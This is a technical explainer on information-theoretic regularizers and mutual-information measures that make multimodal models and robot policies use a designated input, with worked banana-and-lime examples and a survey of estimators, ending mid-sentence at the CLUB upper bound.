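# Information-theoretic regularizers that force models to use a designated input

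## Models that ignore an input, and the information theory needed to describe them

Information-theoretic regularizers are terms added to a machine-learning model's training loss to stop the model from ignoring an input that its designer wants it to use. Many models take several inputs, such as a picture and a question, or a camera view and an instruction to a robot. Often one input predicts the right output nearly as well as all of them together, and training can then produce a model that relies on that input and neglects the rest. The regularizers measure how much the output depends on each input, in the units of information theory, and lower the loss when the output depends more on the intended input.

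Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a banana and asked what colour the banana is. It answers "yellow", but it would give the same answer for a blank photograph, because "yellow" was nearly always the right answer to questions about banana colour in its training data. This answer is usually right, but the model also gives it when the banana is green. The photograph is the designated input, the one the designer wants the answer to depend on. The wording of the question is a shortcut, because it predicts the training answers well enough for the model to do without the photograph.

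Real models behave similarly. *VQA* (2015), which introduced a large set of questions about photographs, used the same banana example to explain why models that never saw a picture did so well. A model that read only the question got 48.76% of the answers right, and the same model with the picture got 53.74%. On questions beginning "what color", the model got 33% right from the question alone and 44% with the picture, while people who could see the picture got 86%. A year later, *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) paired each question with two similar pictures that call for different answers, and every model tested did worse. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) instead changed the answer frequencies between training and test, so that "white" might be the most common color in one and "black" in the other.

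Newer models have the same problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six standard benchmarks and found that four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the images, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on the held-out questions.

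These results show that the questions can be guessed without the picture, but not that a model ignores the picture when it has one. Other tests suggest that models do use the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used questions that the text does not give away, and six open-weight models fell from 40–69% correct with the image to 5–9% without it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, recoloured objects in photographs, including a banana that they made purple, and six models named the colour shown on 64–79% of the undegraded images. Asking about "the banana" instead of "the object" lowered the probability of that answer by only 0.04 to 0.09. The degree to which models neglect the image therefore varies a good deal with the data.

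### Why ordinary training permits it

Models that answer questions are usually trained with cross-entropy loss. The loss on each training example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, and the overall loss is the average across examples. Because it depends only on these probabilities, the loss doesn't measure which input the model used to produce them.

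Suppose the training set holds 100 examples, half about bananas and half about limes (which turn yellow when ripe). Each example pairs a question about a fruit's colour with a picture of that fruit, and the correct answer is always the colour in the picture.

| | Picture shows yellow | Picture shows green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a banana | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Question about a lime | 5 | 45 | 50 |
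| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A model that reads the picture perfectly gives probability 1 to every correct answer, so its loss is zero. A model that ignores the picture does best by matching the answer frequencies, which for a banana means giving probability 0.9 to yellow and 0.1 to green. Its average loss in bits, using base-2 logarithms, is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.469 per example. Using the picture can therefore reduce this loss by at most 0.469 bits per example, and that reduction is the only incentive training provides to use it. If only one banana in a hundred were green and one lime in a hundred yellow, the maximum reduction would be 0.081 bits.

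An incentive that small can have little effect when the model already predicts well from another input. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, suspect that this happens in models built on a language model, where the text side starts close to its best possible performance and leaves the vision side little error to learn from. Xie and Alanwar showed the effect clearly in a robot policy, the model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They painted a coloured square on every training image, with one colour per task, so the square alone identified the task. After about 15,000 training steps, the policy still made almost no use of the square. When the instruction and square disagreed, it followed the instruction 92% of the time, against 93% for a policy trained without squares. The policy could already fit the data using the instruction,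 so using the square could not improve the fit.

### Entropy and mutual information

Write A for the correct answer, Q for the question and V for the picture. The *entropy* of A is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing any input:

H(A) = Σ p(a) log₂ (1/p(a))

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, calls the logarithm the surprise of an outcome. Surprise is large for rare outcomes and zero for outcomes that are certain, and entropy is the average surprise. In the table, yellow and green are equally common, so H(A) = 1 bit. *Conditional entropy*, H(A | Q), is the average uncertainty about A that remains after reading the question. Here it is 0.469 bits, the same sum as before.

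*Mutual information* is the difference between the two, the amount by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; Q) = H(A) − H(A | Q)

For the question, this gives 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The picture determines the colour, so I(A; V) = 1 bit. Mutual information is symmetric and never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. According to *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a robot policy can learn a shortcut from an irrelevant visual cue once that cue has positive mutual information with the instructed task in the training data.

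*Conditional mutual information* is what one variable still adds when a third is already known:

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here I(A; V | Q) is 0.469 − 0 = 0.469 bits, which is also the gap in loss between the model that uses the image and the one that ignores it. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the best model that ignores the image always has a loss exactly I(A; V | Q) higher than the best model overall. If every banana in the data were yellow and every lime green, I(A; V | Q) would be zero and the two models would have identical losses, so more data of the same kind could not favour either model.

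Robot data can come close to that extreme. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LangForce* that people often record demonstrations by repeating one task in one scene, so that a cabinet in view nearly always means "open the cabinet". Given the scene, the information that instruction and action share cannot exceed the remaining uncertainty about the instruction, which is close to zero. A policy they trained without instructions succeeded in 86% to nearly 100% of trials on three sets of simulated tasks where each scene had one task. On a fourth set, where the same scene served several tasks, it succeeded in 9.8% of trials, against 97.4% for a policy that received the instructions.

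*Pointwise mutual information* applies the same idea to a single pair of values:

pmi(a; q) = log₂ [ p(a, q) / (p(a) p(q)) ]

Pointwise mutual information compares how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur if the two were independent. "Yellow" with a banana question has probability 0.45, against 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under independence, which gives log₂ 1.8 = 0.85 bits. "Green" with a banana question gives log₂ 0.2 = −2.32 bits. A negative value, which *Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information* (2018) stresses is possible, means that the pair occurs less often than it would under independence. The average weighted by frequency is never negative, and here it is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.531 bits, which is I(A; Q) again. Training methods often use the pointwise version because they process one example at a time.

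*Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D(P ‖ R) = Σ P(a) log₂ (P(a)/R(a))

Let P be the distribution of colours among bananas (0.9 yellow, 0.1 green) and R the distribution among all the fruit (0.5 and 0.5). Then D(P ‖ R) = 0.531 bits, which Scarlett (2025) explains in *CS5275 Lecture 8* as the penalty for assuming R when the truth is P. Swapping the two gives 0.737 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Mutual information is the average divergence between the distribution of answers after reading the question and the distribution before. Bananas and limes happen to give the same divergence in this table, so I(A; Q) is also 0.531 bits. Many of the trainable estimates of mutual information start from this average divergence.

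The quantities so far describe the data, but a regularizer has to act on the model's own output, Y. Cao and Xu (2020), in *Better Long-Range Dependency By Bootstrapping A Mutual Information Regularizer*, distinguish the information between variables in the data, which is fixed, from the information under the model, which training can change. For the model's output, plain and conditional mutual information can differ greatly. If the picture-blind model samples its answers with its probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its output still has 0.531 bits of mutual information with the picture, because the picture shows a banana whenever the question mentions one. Only the conditional mutual information, I(Y; V | Q), is zero. "Using" an input has more than one meaning, but plain mutual information is plainly the wrong measure of it, since it credits this model with using the picture.

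### The chain rule and the data processing inequality

The *chain rule* splits the information from two sources into a sum:

I(A; Q, V) = I(A; Q) + I(A; V | Q)

In the table, 1 = 0.531 + 0.469 because a person can learn two things one after the other, and the second can only remove uncertainty that the first left behind. Either input can come first, but the order changes how much credit each one gets. If the person reads the picture first, it gets the full bit and the question adds nothing. If they read the question first, the picture gets only 0.469 bits. The total is the same either way, so the designer has to decide which input deserves the credit.

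The *data processing inequality* concerns what happens inside the model. If Z is computed from V alone, then

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; V)

Anyone who has the picture V can compute Z, so Z adds no information about the answer A beyond what V provides. Bédard's proof applies the chain rule twice. The information V and Z together provide about A equals I(A; V) plus what Z adds to V, which is zero. It also equals I(A; Z) plus what V adds to Z, which is zero or more. So I(A; Z) cannot exceed I(A; V).

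Suppose the vision part of the model keeps only the shape of the fruit. Its representation, the internal vector that the later layers work from, then holds 0.531 bits about the answer, the same bits that the question already supplied. No later layer can recover the colour. The inequality also makes it possible to control a model through its representations, since limiting the information in a representation limits the information in everything computed from it. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, note that this is true for any network architecture.

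### The general form of the regularizer

A regularizer is a term in the training loss that favours some solutions over others on grounds the data do not supply. Here the grounds are the designer's knowledge of which input ought to matter. Write D for the designated input, O for the other inputs, Y for the output and Z for the representation that the model makes of the other inputs. The general form is then

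total loss = task loss − λ · I(Y; D | O) + μ · I(Z; O)

where λ and μ are weights, zero or larger, that set the strength of each term. Particular methods drop one of the terms, or measure the information at a different point in the network. Wen and colleagues arrange a large part of the research on models with several kinds of input in a similar way, as weighted sums of rewards for information and charges for carrying it.

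In the banana table, the model that uses the picture has a task loss of 0, and the first term lowers its total loss by 0.469λ. The second term adds nothing, because the picture shows both the fruit and its colour, so the model doesn't need the question. The picture-blind model has a task loss of 0.469. The first term doesn't lower its loss, and the second adds μ because the model needs one bit from the question to identify the fruit. The two terms widen the gap between the models' losses from 0.469 to 0.469(1 + λ) + μ.

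With one odd-coloured fruit in a hundred, the gap is 0.081(1 + λ) + μ. The first term is weak here because, for a model that answers correctly, λ multiplies the same small quantity, 0.081, that made the picture easy to ignore. The second term does not shrink when odd colours are rare. But in most real tasks the question also determines which object to look at, so a penalty large enough to block the question would ruin the answers.

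Ahmed and colleagues prove that a reward of the first kind works in principle. If the picture adds any information, no picture-blind model minimizes the combined loss, whatever positive weight the reward is given. This proof is weaker support for the reward than it looks, because it only covers the minimum of the loss. When Ahmed and colleagues trained a model with the exact term from their proof, it kept answering questions about blank and mismatched pictures about as often as before. That result agrees with another part of their argument, that comparing pictures with one another never teaches a model what to answer when it has no valid picture.

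The two added terms correspond to two strategies. *Maximizing* methods raise the information between the output and the designated input. In language modelling, nearby words predict the next word so well that a model learns little from distant ones, so Cao and Xu rewarded mutual information between neighbouring sentences. Lian and colleagues subtract from the robot's loss a weighted estimate of the pointwise information between action and instruction, given the scene. *Limiting* methods restrict the information that comes from other inputs and rely on the task loss to make the model use whatever is still available. *Conditional Information Bottleneck for Multimodal Fusion* (2025), a method for detecting sarcasm from several kinds of input, penalizes information that passes from one input into the model's internal state, while rewarding whatever part of that state helps to predict the label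 once another input is known. Both strategies need values for information quantities that can be calculated directly from the banana table. Nobody has the full table of probabilities for photographs and sentences, so the training procedure has to estimate these quantities from samples.

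## What it means for a model to use an input

Because plain mutual information credits even the picture-blind model with using the picture, a designer who wants to reward use has to say what else it requires. Researchers work with at least four definitions:

- *Correlation.* The output and the input have positive mutual information, I(Y; D) > 0.
- *Conditional information.* The output still tells something about the input to someone who knows all the other inputs, I(Y; D | O) > 0.
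- *Causal effect.* The output changes when an experimenter changes this input and holds the others fixed. Such a change is an *intervention*.
- *Usable information.* A predictor of limited power does better with the input than without it.

A causal effect depends only on the model, and an experimenter can look for it using combinations of inputs that never occur in the data. The other three also depend on how often each combination occurs.

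### Two test cases

Suppose a model receives two input bits, D and O, which are independent flips of a fair coin. Its output Y is their *exclusive-or*, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Y is uncorrelated with either bit alone. Given only D, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(Y; D) = 0. Someone who already knows O can work out Y from D, so I(Y; D | O) = 1 bit. The model needs both bits for every answer, because flipping either one while the other stays the same always flips the output.

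Averaging can also hide the causal effect. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, point out that a standard measure, the average causal effect, is zero for an exclusive-or. It compares how often the output is 1 when an experimenter sets D to 1 and when the experimenter sets D to 0, and both frequencies are one half. The effect appears only in comparisons that hold O fixed.

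Let D and O be copies of a single fair coin flip, and let the model output O without reading D. D still has 1 bit of mutual information with the output. Its conditional information given O is zero, because knowing O is enough to know the output. Zero is the right value for D, since flipping D alone doesn't change the output. But the conditional information of O given D is also zero, even though the model reads O, because knowing D is enough to know the output too.

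| | Exclusive-or: either bit | Duplicates: the bit the model reads | Duplicates: the unread bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the output | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Conditional information, given the other bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Effect of flipping this bit alone | output flips | output flips | none |
| Extra usable information, given the other bit | 0 or 1 bit, depending on the predictor | 0 bits | 0 bits |

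Only the row on flipping is right in every column. The conditional information I(Y; D | O) can be zero whether or not the model reads D, but a positive value proves that it does, as long as O includes every other input. If a model never responds to D, its output depends only on O and perhaps on random noise, and neither adds information about D once O is known.

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues accordingly require any measure of causal strength to be at least as large as the conditional information. To compute their own measure, they cut the link from one input to the output, feed in independent random values instead, and take the KL divergence between the distributions before and after the cut. The measure is 1 bit for each input of the exclusive-or, 1 bit for the duplicate that the model reads, and 0 bits for the duplicate that it doesn't read.

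*Partial information decomposition* explains why the two cases give opposite results. *How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) uses it to split the information that a picture and a question jointly provide about an answer into four parts: redundant information, which either source provides alone; information unique to the picture; information unique to the question; and synergistic information, which only the two together provide. Plain mutual information with the picture is the redundant part plus the picture's unique part. Conditional information is the picture's unique part plus the synergistic part. Plain mutual information is therefore zero for an exclusive-or, where all the information is synergistic, and conditional information is zero for a pair of duplicates, where all of it is redundant. In the banana table, 0.531 bits are redundant and 0.469 are unique to the picture.

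Wu and colleagues estimated these parts at every layer of two LLaVA models, which answer questions about pictures. At the last layer, about 82% of the information came only from the question's positions and about 6% only from the picture's positions. Earlier layers had already copied information from the picture into the question's positions, so the low figure doesn't mean the models ignored the picture. When the researchers cut the connections that do this copying, the information unique to the picture's positions increased. Determining which input a model uses therefore requires tracing the information back to the input itself.

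Duplicates also complicate methods that explain a model's output by dividing the credit for it among the inputs. A common method, the Shapley value, averages what each input adds over every order of adding them. Computing it requires filling in values for the inputs not yet added. The observational version draws values that usually accompany the known inputs, while the interventional version draws them without regard to the known inputs. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two identical bits, only one of which the model reads. When the output is 1, it exceeds its average by 0.5. The observational version credits each bit with 0.25 of this, while the interventional version credits all 0.5 to the bit that the model reads.

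*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) tested the interventional and observational methods as ways to advise loan applicants who want a model to predict a lower risk of default. Changing the features that the interventional method picked out lowered the predicted risk much more than changing those that the observational method picked out, because the observational method spreads credit to correlated features that the model may not use at all.

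### Demanding that an input have no effect

A designer can also state the goal in terms of the shortcut. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define a model f as *counterfactually invariant* to an unwanted factor W if

f(X(w)) = f(X(w′)) for all values w and w′

where X(w) is the input as it would have been had W been w and all else stayed the same. One of their examples is a model that reads a product review and predicts how many people will vote it helpful. If the designer thinks that sentiment shouldn't matter, then changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should leave the prediction alone.

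Being invariant to a shortcut is different from using the designated input. A model that always outputs the same number is invariant to all its inputs because it uses none of them. Invariance leads to use only when the training loss also penalizes errors and the designated input is the only remaining way to avoid them. Requiring invariance can also be too strict, since an answer about a photograph should depend on the question.

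Nobody can check the definition on ordinary data, since the same review with the opposite sentiment doesn't exist. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that every invariant model must meet and that ordinary data can reveal. Which condition applies depends on how the data arose:

- If the text causes the label, as a review's text causes its helpful votes, and some outside cause links W to the label, then I(f(X); W) must be zero.
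- If the label causes the text, as a viewer's rating of a film shapes the review, then I(f(X); W | label) must be zero.

The two conditions usually conflict. Suppose W is a film's genre and horror films get lower ratings. A model that predicts every rating correctly meets the conditional requirement, but its output is correlated with genre, so it fails the unconditional one. A designer who picks the wrong condition may throw away information the model needs or fail to get invariance.

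Even the right independence condition is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. For example, the exclusive-or of two independent, fair bits has no mutual information with either bit, although flipping either one always changes the output. Veitch and colleagues explain that invariance concerns individual examples, while independence concerns whole distributions. They still found that enforcing the right condition worked well on text classification. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023), which re-derives the conditions for factors that need not be discrete, describes conditional independence as one of the only testable consequences of invariance. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), Wang, Zhao and colleagues accept independence as a weaker condition for models that score chatbot responses, because it is very hard to produce a copy of a response that differs only in length.

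### The ceiling set by the training data

For a robot policy, the designated input is the instruction and the other input is the scene. The limit that Lian and colleagues pointed out for such policies follows from the symmetry of mutual information, which turns the conditional information into a reduction in uncertainty about the instruction:

I(action; instruction | scene) = H(instruction | scene) − H(instruction | scene, action)

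The last term is an entropy over a list of possible instructions, and such an entropy is never negative. Dropping it gives

I(action; instruction | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene)

The action does not appear on the right-hand side, which is a property of the data and limits every policy that could be run on them.

Suppose a data set contains two equally likely instructions, "open the drawer" and "close the drawer", and the scene predicts the right one 99% of the time. An observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the instruction before seeing the scene and 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) = 0.081 bits after seeing it. A policy that carries out every instruction perfectly therefore has at most 0.081 bits of conditional information, while a policy that never reads the instruction has zero. The gap in plain mutual information is also 0.081 bits, because the perfect policy gets 1 bit and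 a policy that does whatever the scene suggests gets 0.919.

In these data, only one demonstration in a hundred has an instruction other than the usual one, so any measure of conditional information will be low even if the policy follows the instruction well. A low value therefore doesn't distinguish a good policy from a bad one. Nearly all the evidence comes from those rare demonstrations, and collecting more data of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't raise the maximum value it can reach.

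*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same ceiling and measures it by training a classifier to guess the instruction from one randomly chosen camera frame. The remaining uncertainty about the instruction was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ on a set of simulated tasks with 10 instructions, and 0.072 on a more varied set, built for the paper, with 75. The second figure is about 0.1 bits if the paper uses natural logarithms, as is usual, whereas 75 equally likely instructions would carry 6.2 bits. Even the varied set may leave so little uncertainty because a frame from the middle of a demonstration often shows the arm already reaching for the right object. If the classifier was trained on the same frames used for the measurement, memorizing them would also have lowered the figures.

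An experimenter can raise this upper limit on conditional information by pairing scenes with swapped instructions. If a coin flip decides which of two instructions accompanies each scene, H(instruction | scene) is 1 bit. The perfect policy can then show 1 bit of conditional information, while the policy that ignores the instruction still shows none. *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (2016) generalizes the idea. One of its measures replaces the observed frequencies of an input with equal ones, and another uses the frequencies that maximize the information transmitted. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues would call the result *potential* influence, as opposed to the *factual* influence that an input has at its usual frequencies. They prefer factual influence because sparse data provide little evidence about the effects of rare inputs. This objection is weaker for a trained model, since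 an experimenter can run it on any input.

Swapping is more useful for measurement than for training. An experimenter can check whether the action changes by running the policy twice, but training on a swapped pair requires someone to supply the right action, because the original data contain no demonstration of it. A regularizer that rewards only information can't identify the right action. A policy that opens the drawer when told to close it, and closes it when told to open it, also has a full bit of conditional information.

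A low success rate on swapped instructions doesn't prove that a policy ignores the instruction. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two well-known policies succeeded in 0% of trials when the instruction named a different object in a familiar scene. A policy could score zero on that test because it ignores the instruction, or because it responds to the instruction but can't perform the new task.

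### Information that a model can exploit

Mutual information measures how much an observer with unlimited computing power could learn about one variable from another. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted coded messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because enough computation would decode them, but they are useless to an observer who can't break the code.

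Their definition starts from a *predictive family*, the set of predictors that the observer is able to use. They write it as a script V, and so the quantity often goes by the name *V-information*, but V already stands for the picture, so write F instead. Each predictor f in the family takes an input x, or no input at all, and returns a probability for every possible y. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the family achieves:

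H_F(Y | X) = min over f in F of the average of log₂ (1 / f[x](y))

H_F(Y) is the same quantity when the predictors get no input. The usable information is the difference between the two:

I_F(X → Y) = H_F(Y) − H_F(Y | X)

The family must also allow its predictors to ignore the input, so the difference is never negative. If F contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If F contains only linear predictors with Gaussian error of fixed variance, usable information equals the variance that linear regression can explain.

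The notation has an arrow because usable information is not symmetric. Many codes are easy to apply and hard to undo, so the plain text predicts the coded text much better than the coded text predicts the plain text. Usable information also violates the data processing inequality. Decoding a message adds nothing to its mutual information with the plans, but it creates usable information, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues argue that the layers of a neural network do the same when they turn pixels into features. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that, conversely, a representation can contain the answer in a form so tangled that little of it is usable.

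Usable information also has a conditional version, which measures how much better the family predicts when it gets D in addition to O. For the exclusive-or, the result depends on the family. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability, and no choice of weights produces an exclusive-or. Its best prediction gives each answer probability one half, with or without D, so the extra usable information is zero. A small neural network can compute the exclusive-or exactly, so for that family the extra usable information is 1 bit. For the duplicates, it is zero with any family that can copy a bit.

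Usable information describes what a predictor could get from an input, so it doesn't directly measure what a particular model does. It does help explain why a model ignores the designated input. The other inputs may already reveal nearly everything about the target, in which case the designer needs different data, or the model may not yet be able to extract what the designated input contains.

Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) found a clear case of the second kind in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* They trained two versions of a small language model on the same pictures and text. One read raw pixels, and the other received the pictures through a pretrained vision network. On document pages, seeing the page lowered the raw-pixel model's loss by about 6% and the other model's by 47%. The vision network can't have added information about the text, because it computes everything from the same pixels.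 The obstacle seems to have been training rather than the raw-pixel design, since public models of that design with far more training gain nearly as much from the pages as models with a vision network.

### Measuring use by removing the input

The percentages come from a measure that Ge and colleagues call *visual information gain*. They compute the model's loss on a text twice, once with the real picture and once with a uniform grey picture of the same size, and subtract:

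gain = loss with the grey picture − loss with the real picture

Replacing the picture is an intervention, so the measure handles the duplicate inputs correctly. Blanking a copy raises the loss only if the model uses that copy.

Across four sizes of raw-pixel model and six kinds of picture, the real picture lowered the loss by 3% (for screenshots) to 46% (for charts). The loss alone would have been misleading about how these models learned. On document pages, one model's loss fell by 0.83 nats during training (a nat is 1.44 bits), but blanking the page never raised the loss by more than 0.11 nats. Almost all the improvement was in predicting text from other text. Two runs that differed in batch size ended with nearly the same loss, 1.433 and 1.432 nats. But cutting captioned pictures into squares and shuffling them raised the loss by 0.20 nats in one run and 0.27 in the other, so the runs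 differed in how much they relied on the arrangement of the picture.

Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, use the same name for a similar measure, but with a blurred picture instead of the grey one. They apply it to single examples and words. For the answer "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl", the gain was 0.923 with a matching picture, 0.409 with a picture of a cat that wasn't white, and −0.520 with a picture of a dog. A negative gain means the model would have predicted the answer better without the picture. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that usable information can also be negative for a single example, although its average can't. In one set of training answers, the word "black" had a gain of 6.08 and "a" had 0.03.

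It is tempting to read the average gain as an estimate of I(A; V | Q), the information that the picture adds to the question. Lee and Hwang break the gain down in a way that shows when this is justified. Averaged over the data, it is

gain = I(A; V | Q) + (error without the picture) − (error with the picture)

where each error is the KL divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones. If the model predicts perfectly in both conditions, the errors vanish and the gain is the conditional information. In the banana table that would be 0.469 bits. But a model that has always had pictures might respond to a grey one by giving yellow and green equal probability, whatever the question. Its loss without the picture is then 1 bit, and so is its gain. The extra 0.531 bits come from guessing badly without the picture, not from getting more out of it.

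On captions, the model with the vision network gained 1.49 nats from the picture, against 0.68 for the raw-pixel model. Only 0.49 of the 0.81 difference came from a lower loss with the real picture. The other 0.32 came from a higher loss with the grey one, because a model that has come to rely on pictures predicts worse without them. Ge and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the total gain of two models.

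The error terms also matter for the robot. If a policy guesses as well as the scene allows when the instruction is missing, removing the instruction raises its loss by at most H(instruction | scene). In the drawer example, this limit is 0.081 bits, even for a policy that follows every instruction it gets. In an ablation on the training data, the loss can rise beyond the limit only to the extent that the policy guesses worse than the scene allows.

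The choice of replacement also affects the result. A grey picture is unlike anything in the training data, so Ge and colleagues repeated the measurement with a real picture from another example. On captions, the wrong picture raised the loss of the model with the vision network by 2.09 nats, compared with 1.49 for the grey one, because it misled the model. On charts, the wrong picture raised the loss of the raw-pixel models by 0.36 to 0.59 nats, compared with 0.56 to 0.86 for the grey one, so any other chart would have supplied part of what those models took from the correct one.

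## Estimating mutual information, and how far the estimates can be trusted

There are far too many possible photographs to list in a probability table like the one for bananas and limes. A colour image of just 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and if each can take 256 values, there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images. A realistic data set contains almost none of them and rarely contains the same one twice.

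Estimating mutual information by counting gives a meaningless result when no value occurs twice in the sample. Suppose a sample contains 1,024 picture-caption pairs, with no repeated pictures or captions. Each pair has a frequency of 1/1,024, and so does each picture and each caption. Every pair therefore has a pointwise mutual information of log₂ [(1/1,024) / (1/1,024)²] = 10 bits, and the average is also 10 bits. If someone shuffled the captions so that they had nothing to do with the pictures, the calculation would still give 10 bits.

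An estimator therefore has to assume something about how the probabilities of similar pictures are related. The simplest approach divides every dimension into intervals and counts the examples in each cell of the grid. With ten intervals in each of ten dimensions, the grid has ten billion cells. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) reports that traditional methods often fail beyond about ten dimensions.

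### Nearest neighbours

One widely used method has no grid and trains nothing. It is called KSG, after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. For each pair (x, y) in the sample, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest other pair. It then counts how many other x values lie within that distance of this x, whatever their y, and does the same for y. Tuononen and Hautamäki (2024), in *Improving Numerical Stability of Normalized Mutual Information Estimator on High Dimensions*, give the estimate as

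I(X; Y) ≈ ψ(N) + ψ(k) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)]

where N is the number of pairs, n_x and n_y are the two counts, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm. When the variables depend strongly on each other, points that are close in x are usually close in y too, so the counts are only a little larger than k. With 1,000 pairs and k = 5, counts of 10 give 3.7 nats, and counts of 67 give about zero.

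The estimate can err in either direction. When Tuononen and Hautamäki tested a normalized version on 10,000 samples of Gaussian data, it was too low in 1 or 2 dimensions, too high in 4 to 32, and too low again in 64 to 512. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) write in *CLUB* that the gradient of such estimators is difficult to calculate. This rules them out as a term in a neural network's training loss, but a researcher can still use them to check a trained model.

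### Predicting one variable from the other

A regularizer needs an estimate with a gradient, and most such estimates come from training a second network. The simplest starts from the definition I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y). Train a network q to predict X from Y. Its average loss cannot be lower than H(X | Y), the uncertainty that really remains, so

I(X; Y) ≥ H(X) − average of log₂ (1 / q(x | y))

This is the *Barber–Agakov bound*. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) shows that it falls short of the true value by the average KL divergence between the true distribution of X given Y and the network's, so a bad predictor can only make the estimate too low. In the banana table, the answer has an entropy of 1 bit, and a perfect predictor of the answer from the question gives the true value, 0.531 bits. A predictor that gives the usual colour a probability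 of 0.8 instead of 0.9 has a loss of 0.522 bits, so the bound is 1 − 0.522 = 0.478 bits.

The bound includes H(X), which is easy to calculate for labels or a short list of instructions. Nobody knows it for photographs, but Poole and colleagues point out that it is a constant of the data, so it drops out of the gradient. This holds only if X is the input. If the network predicted the model's output from the input, the bound would instead include the entropy of the output, which changes as the model trains.

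The same argument works when a third variable is known. A network that predicts the designated input D from the output Y and the other inputs O gives a lower bound on I(Y; D | O), with H(D | O) as the constant. For a robot, the network would predict the instruction from the action and the scene.

### Telling true pairs from shuffled ones

Predicting a whole photograph is hard, so a second group of methods trains a network to do something easier. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the distribution of true pairs and that of shuffled pairs, in which each picture gets the caption of a random other picture. A critic T(x, y) learns to score true pairs high and shuffled pairs low. For any critic, the *Donsker–Varadhan bound* holds:

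I(X; Y) ≥ average of T over true pairs − log₂ (average of 2^T over shuffled pairs)

Most papers use e and natural logarithms, which give the answer in nats. The two sides are equal when T is the pointwise mutual information, plus any constant. For banana and lime questions, the pointwise mutual information is 0.85 for the usual colour and −2.32 for the unusual one, which averages 0.531 over true pairs. Shuffling makes both colours equally common, so the average of 2^T is half of 1.8 plus half of 0.2, or 1, and its logarithm is zero. A cruder critic that scores the usual colour +1 and the unusual one −1 gives 0.8 − log₂ 1.25 = 0.478 bits.

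The *Mutual Information Neural Estimator*, or MINE, trains a neural network as the critic and replaces both averages with sample averages, so its estimates are no longer guaranteed to be lower bounds. A few rare shuffled pairs with very high scores can make up most of the average of 2^T. A sample without them gives too small an average, and because MINE subtracts the logarithm of that average, its estimate comes out too high. Poole and colleagues conclude that MINE's estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds. A related estimator, NWJ (after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan), avoids the logarithm and so remains a lower bound on average, but its estimates vary widely between samples.

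*InfoNCE* varies much less. It gives the critic a multiple-choice test. From a batch of K true pairs, the critic takes one x and scores all K values of y, only one of which belongs with it:

I(X; Y) ≥ average of log₂ [2^T(x, its own y) / mean of 2^T(x, y) over all K candidates]

Its own y is one of the K candidates, so the mean is at least 1/K of the numerator and the ratio cannot exceed K. The estimate therefore cannot exceed log₂ K, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128. This limit is not a problem when the mutual information is small. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation*, a 2021 physics paper that derives the limit in a few lines, deals with at most a few bits. For natural images, *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) states that the true value is likely to exceed the limit.

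Raising the limit by one bit requires doubling the batch size. The critic has to score every x with every y, so the number of scores grows with the square of the batch size. Measuring 20 bits would take a batch of about a million pairs and a trillion scores.

### Upper bounds

An upper bound requires more knowledge. Suppose the designer knows the distribution p(y | x) exactly, for example because y is a representation to which the model adds noise of a chosen kind. Then for any distribution q(y),

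I(X; Y) ≤ average of D(p(y | x) ‖ q(y))

This estimate errs on the high side, by the KL divergence between the true overall distribution of y and q. Cheng and colleagues' alternative, the *contrastive log-ratio upper bound* or CLUB, needs no q:

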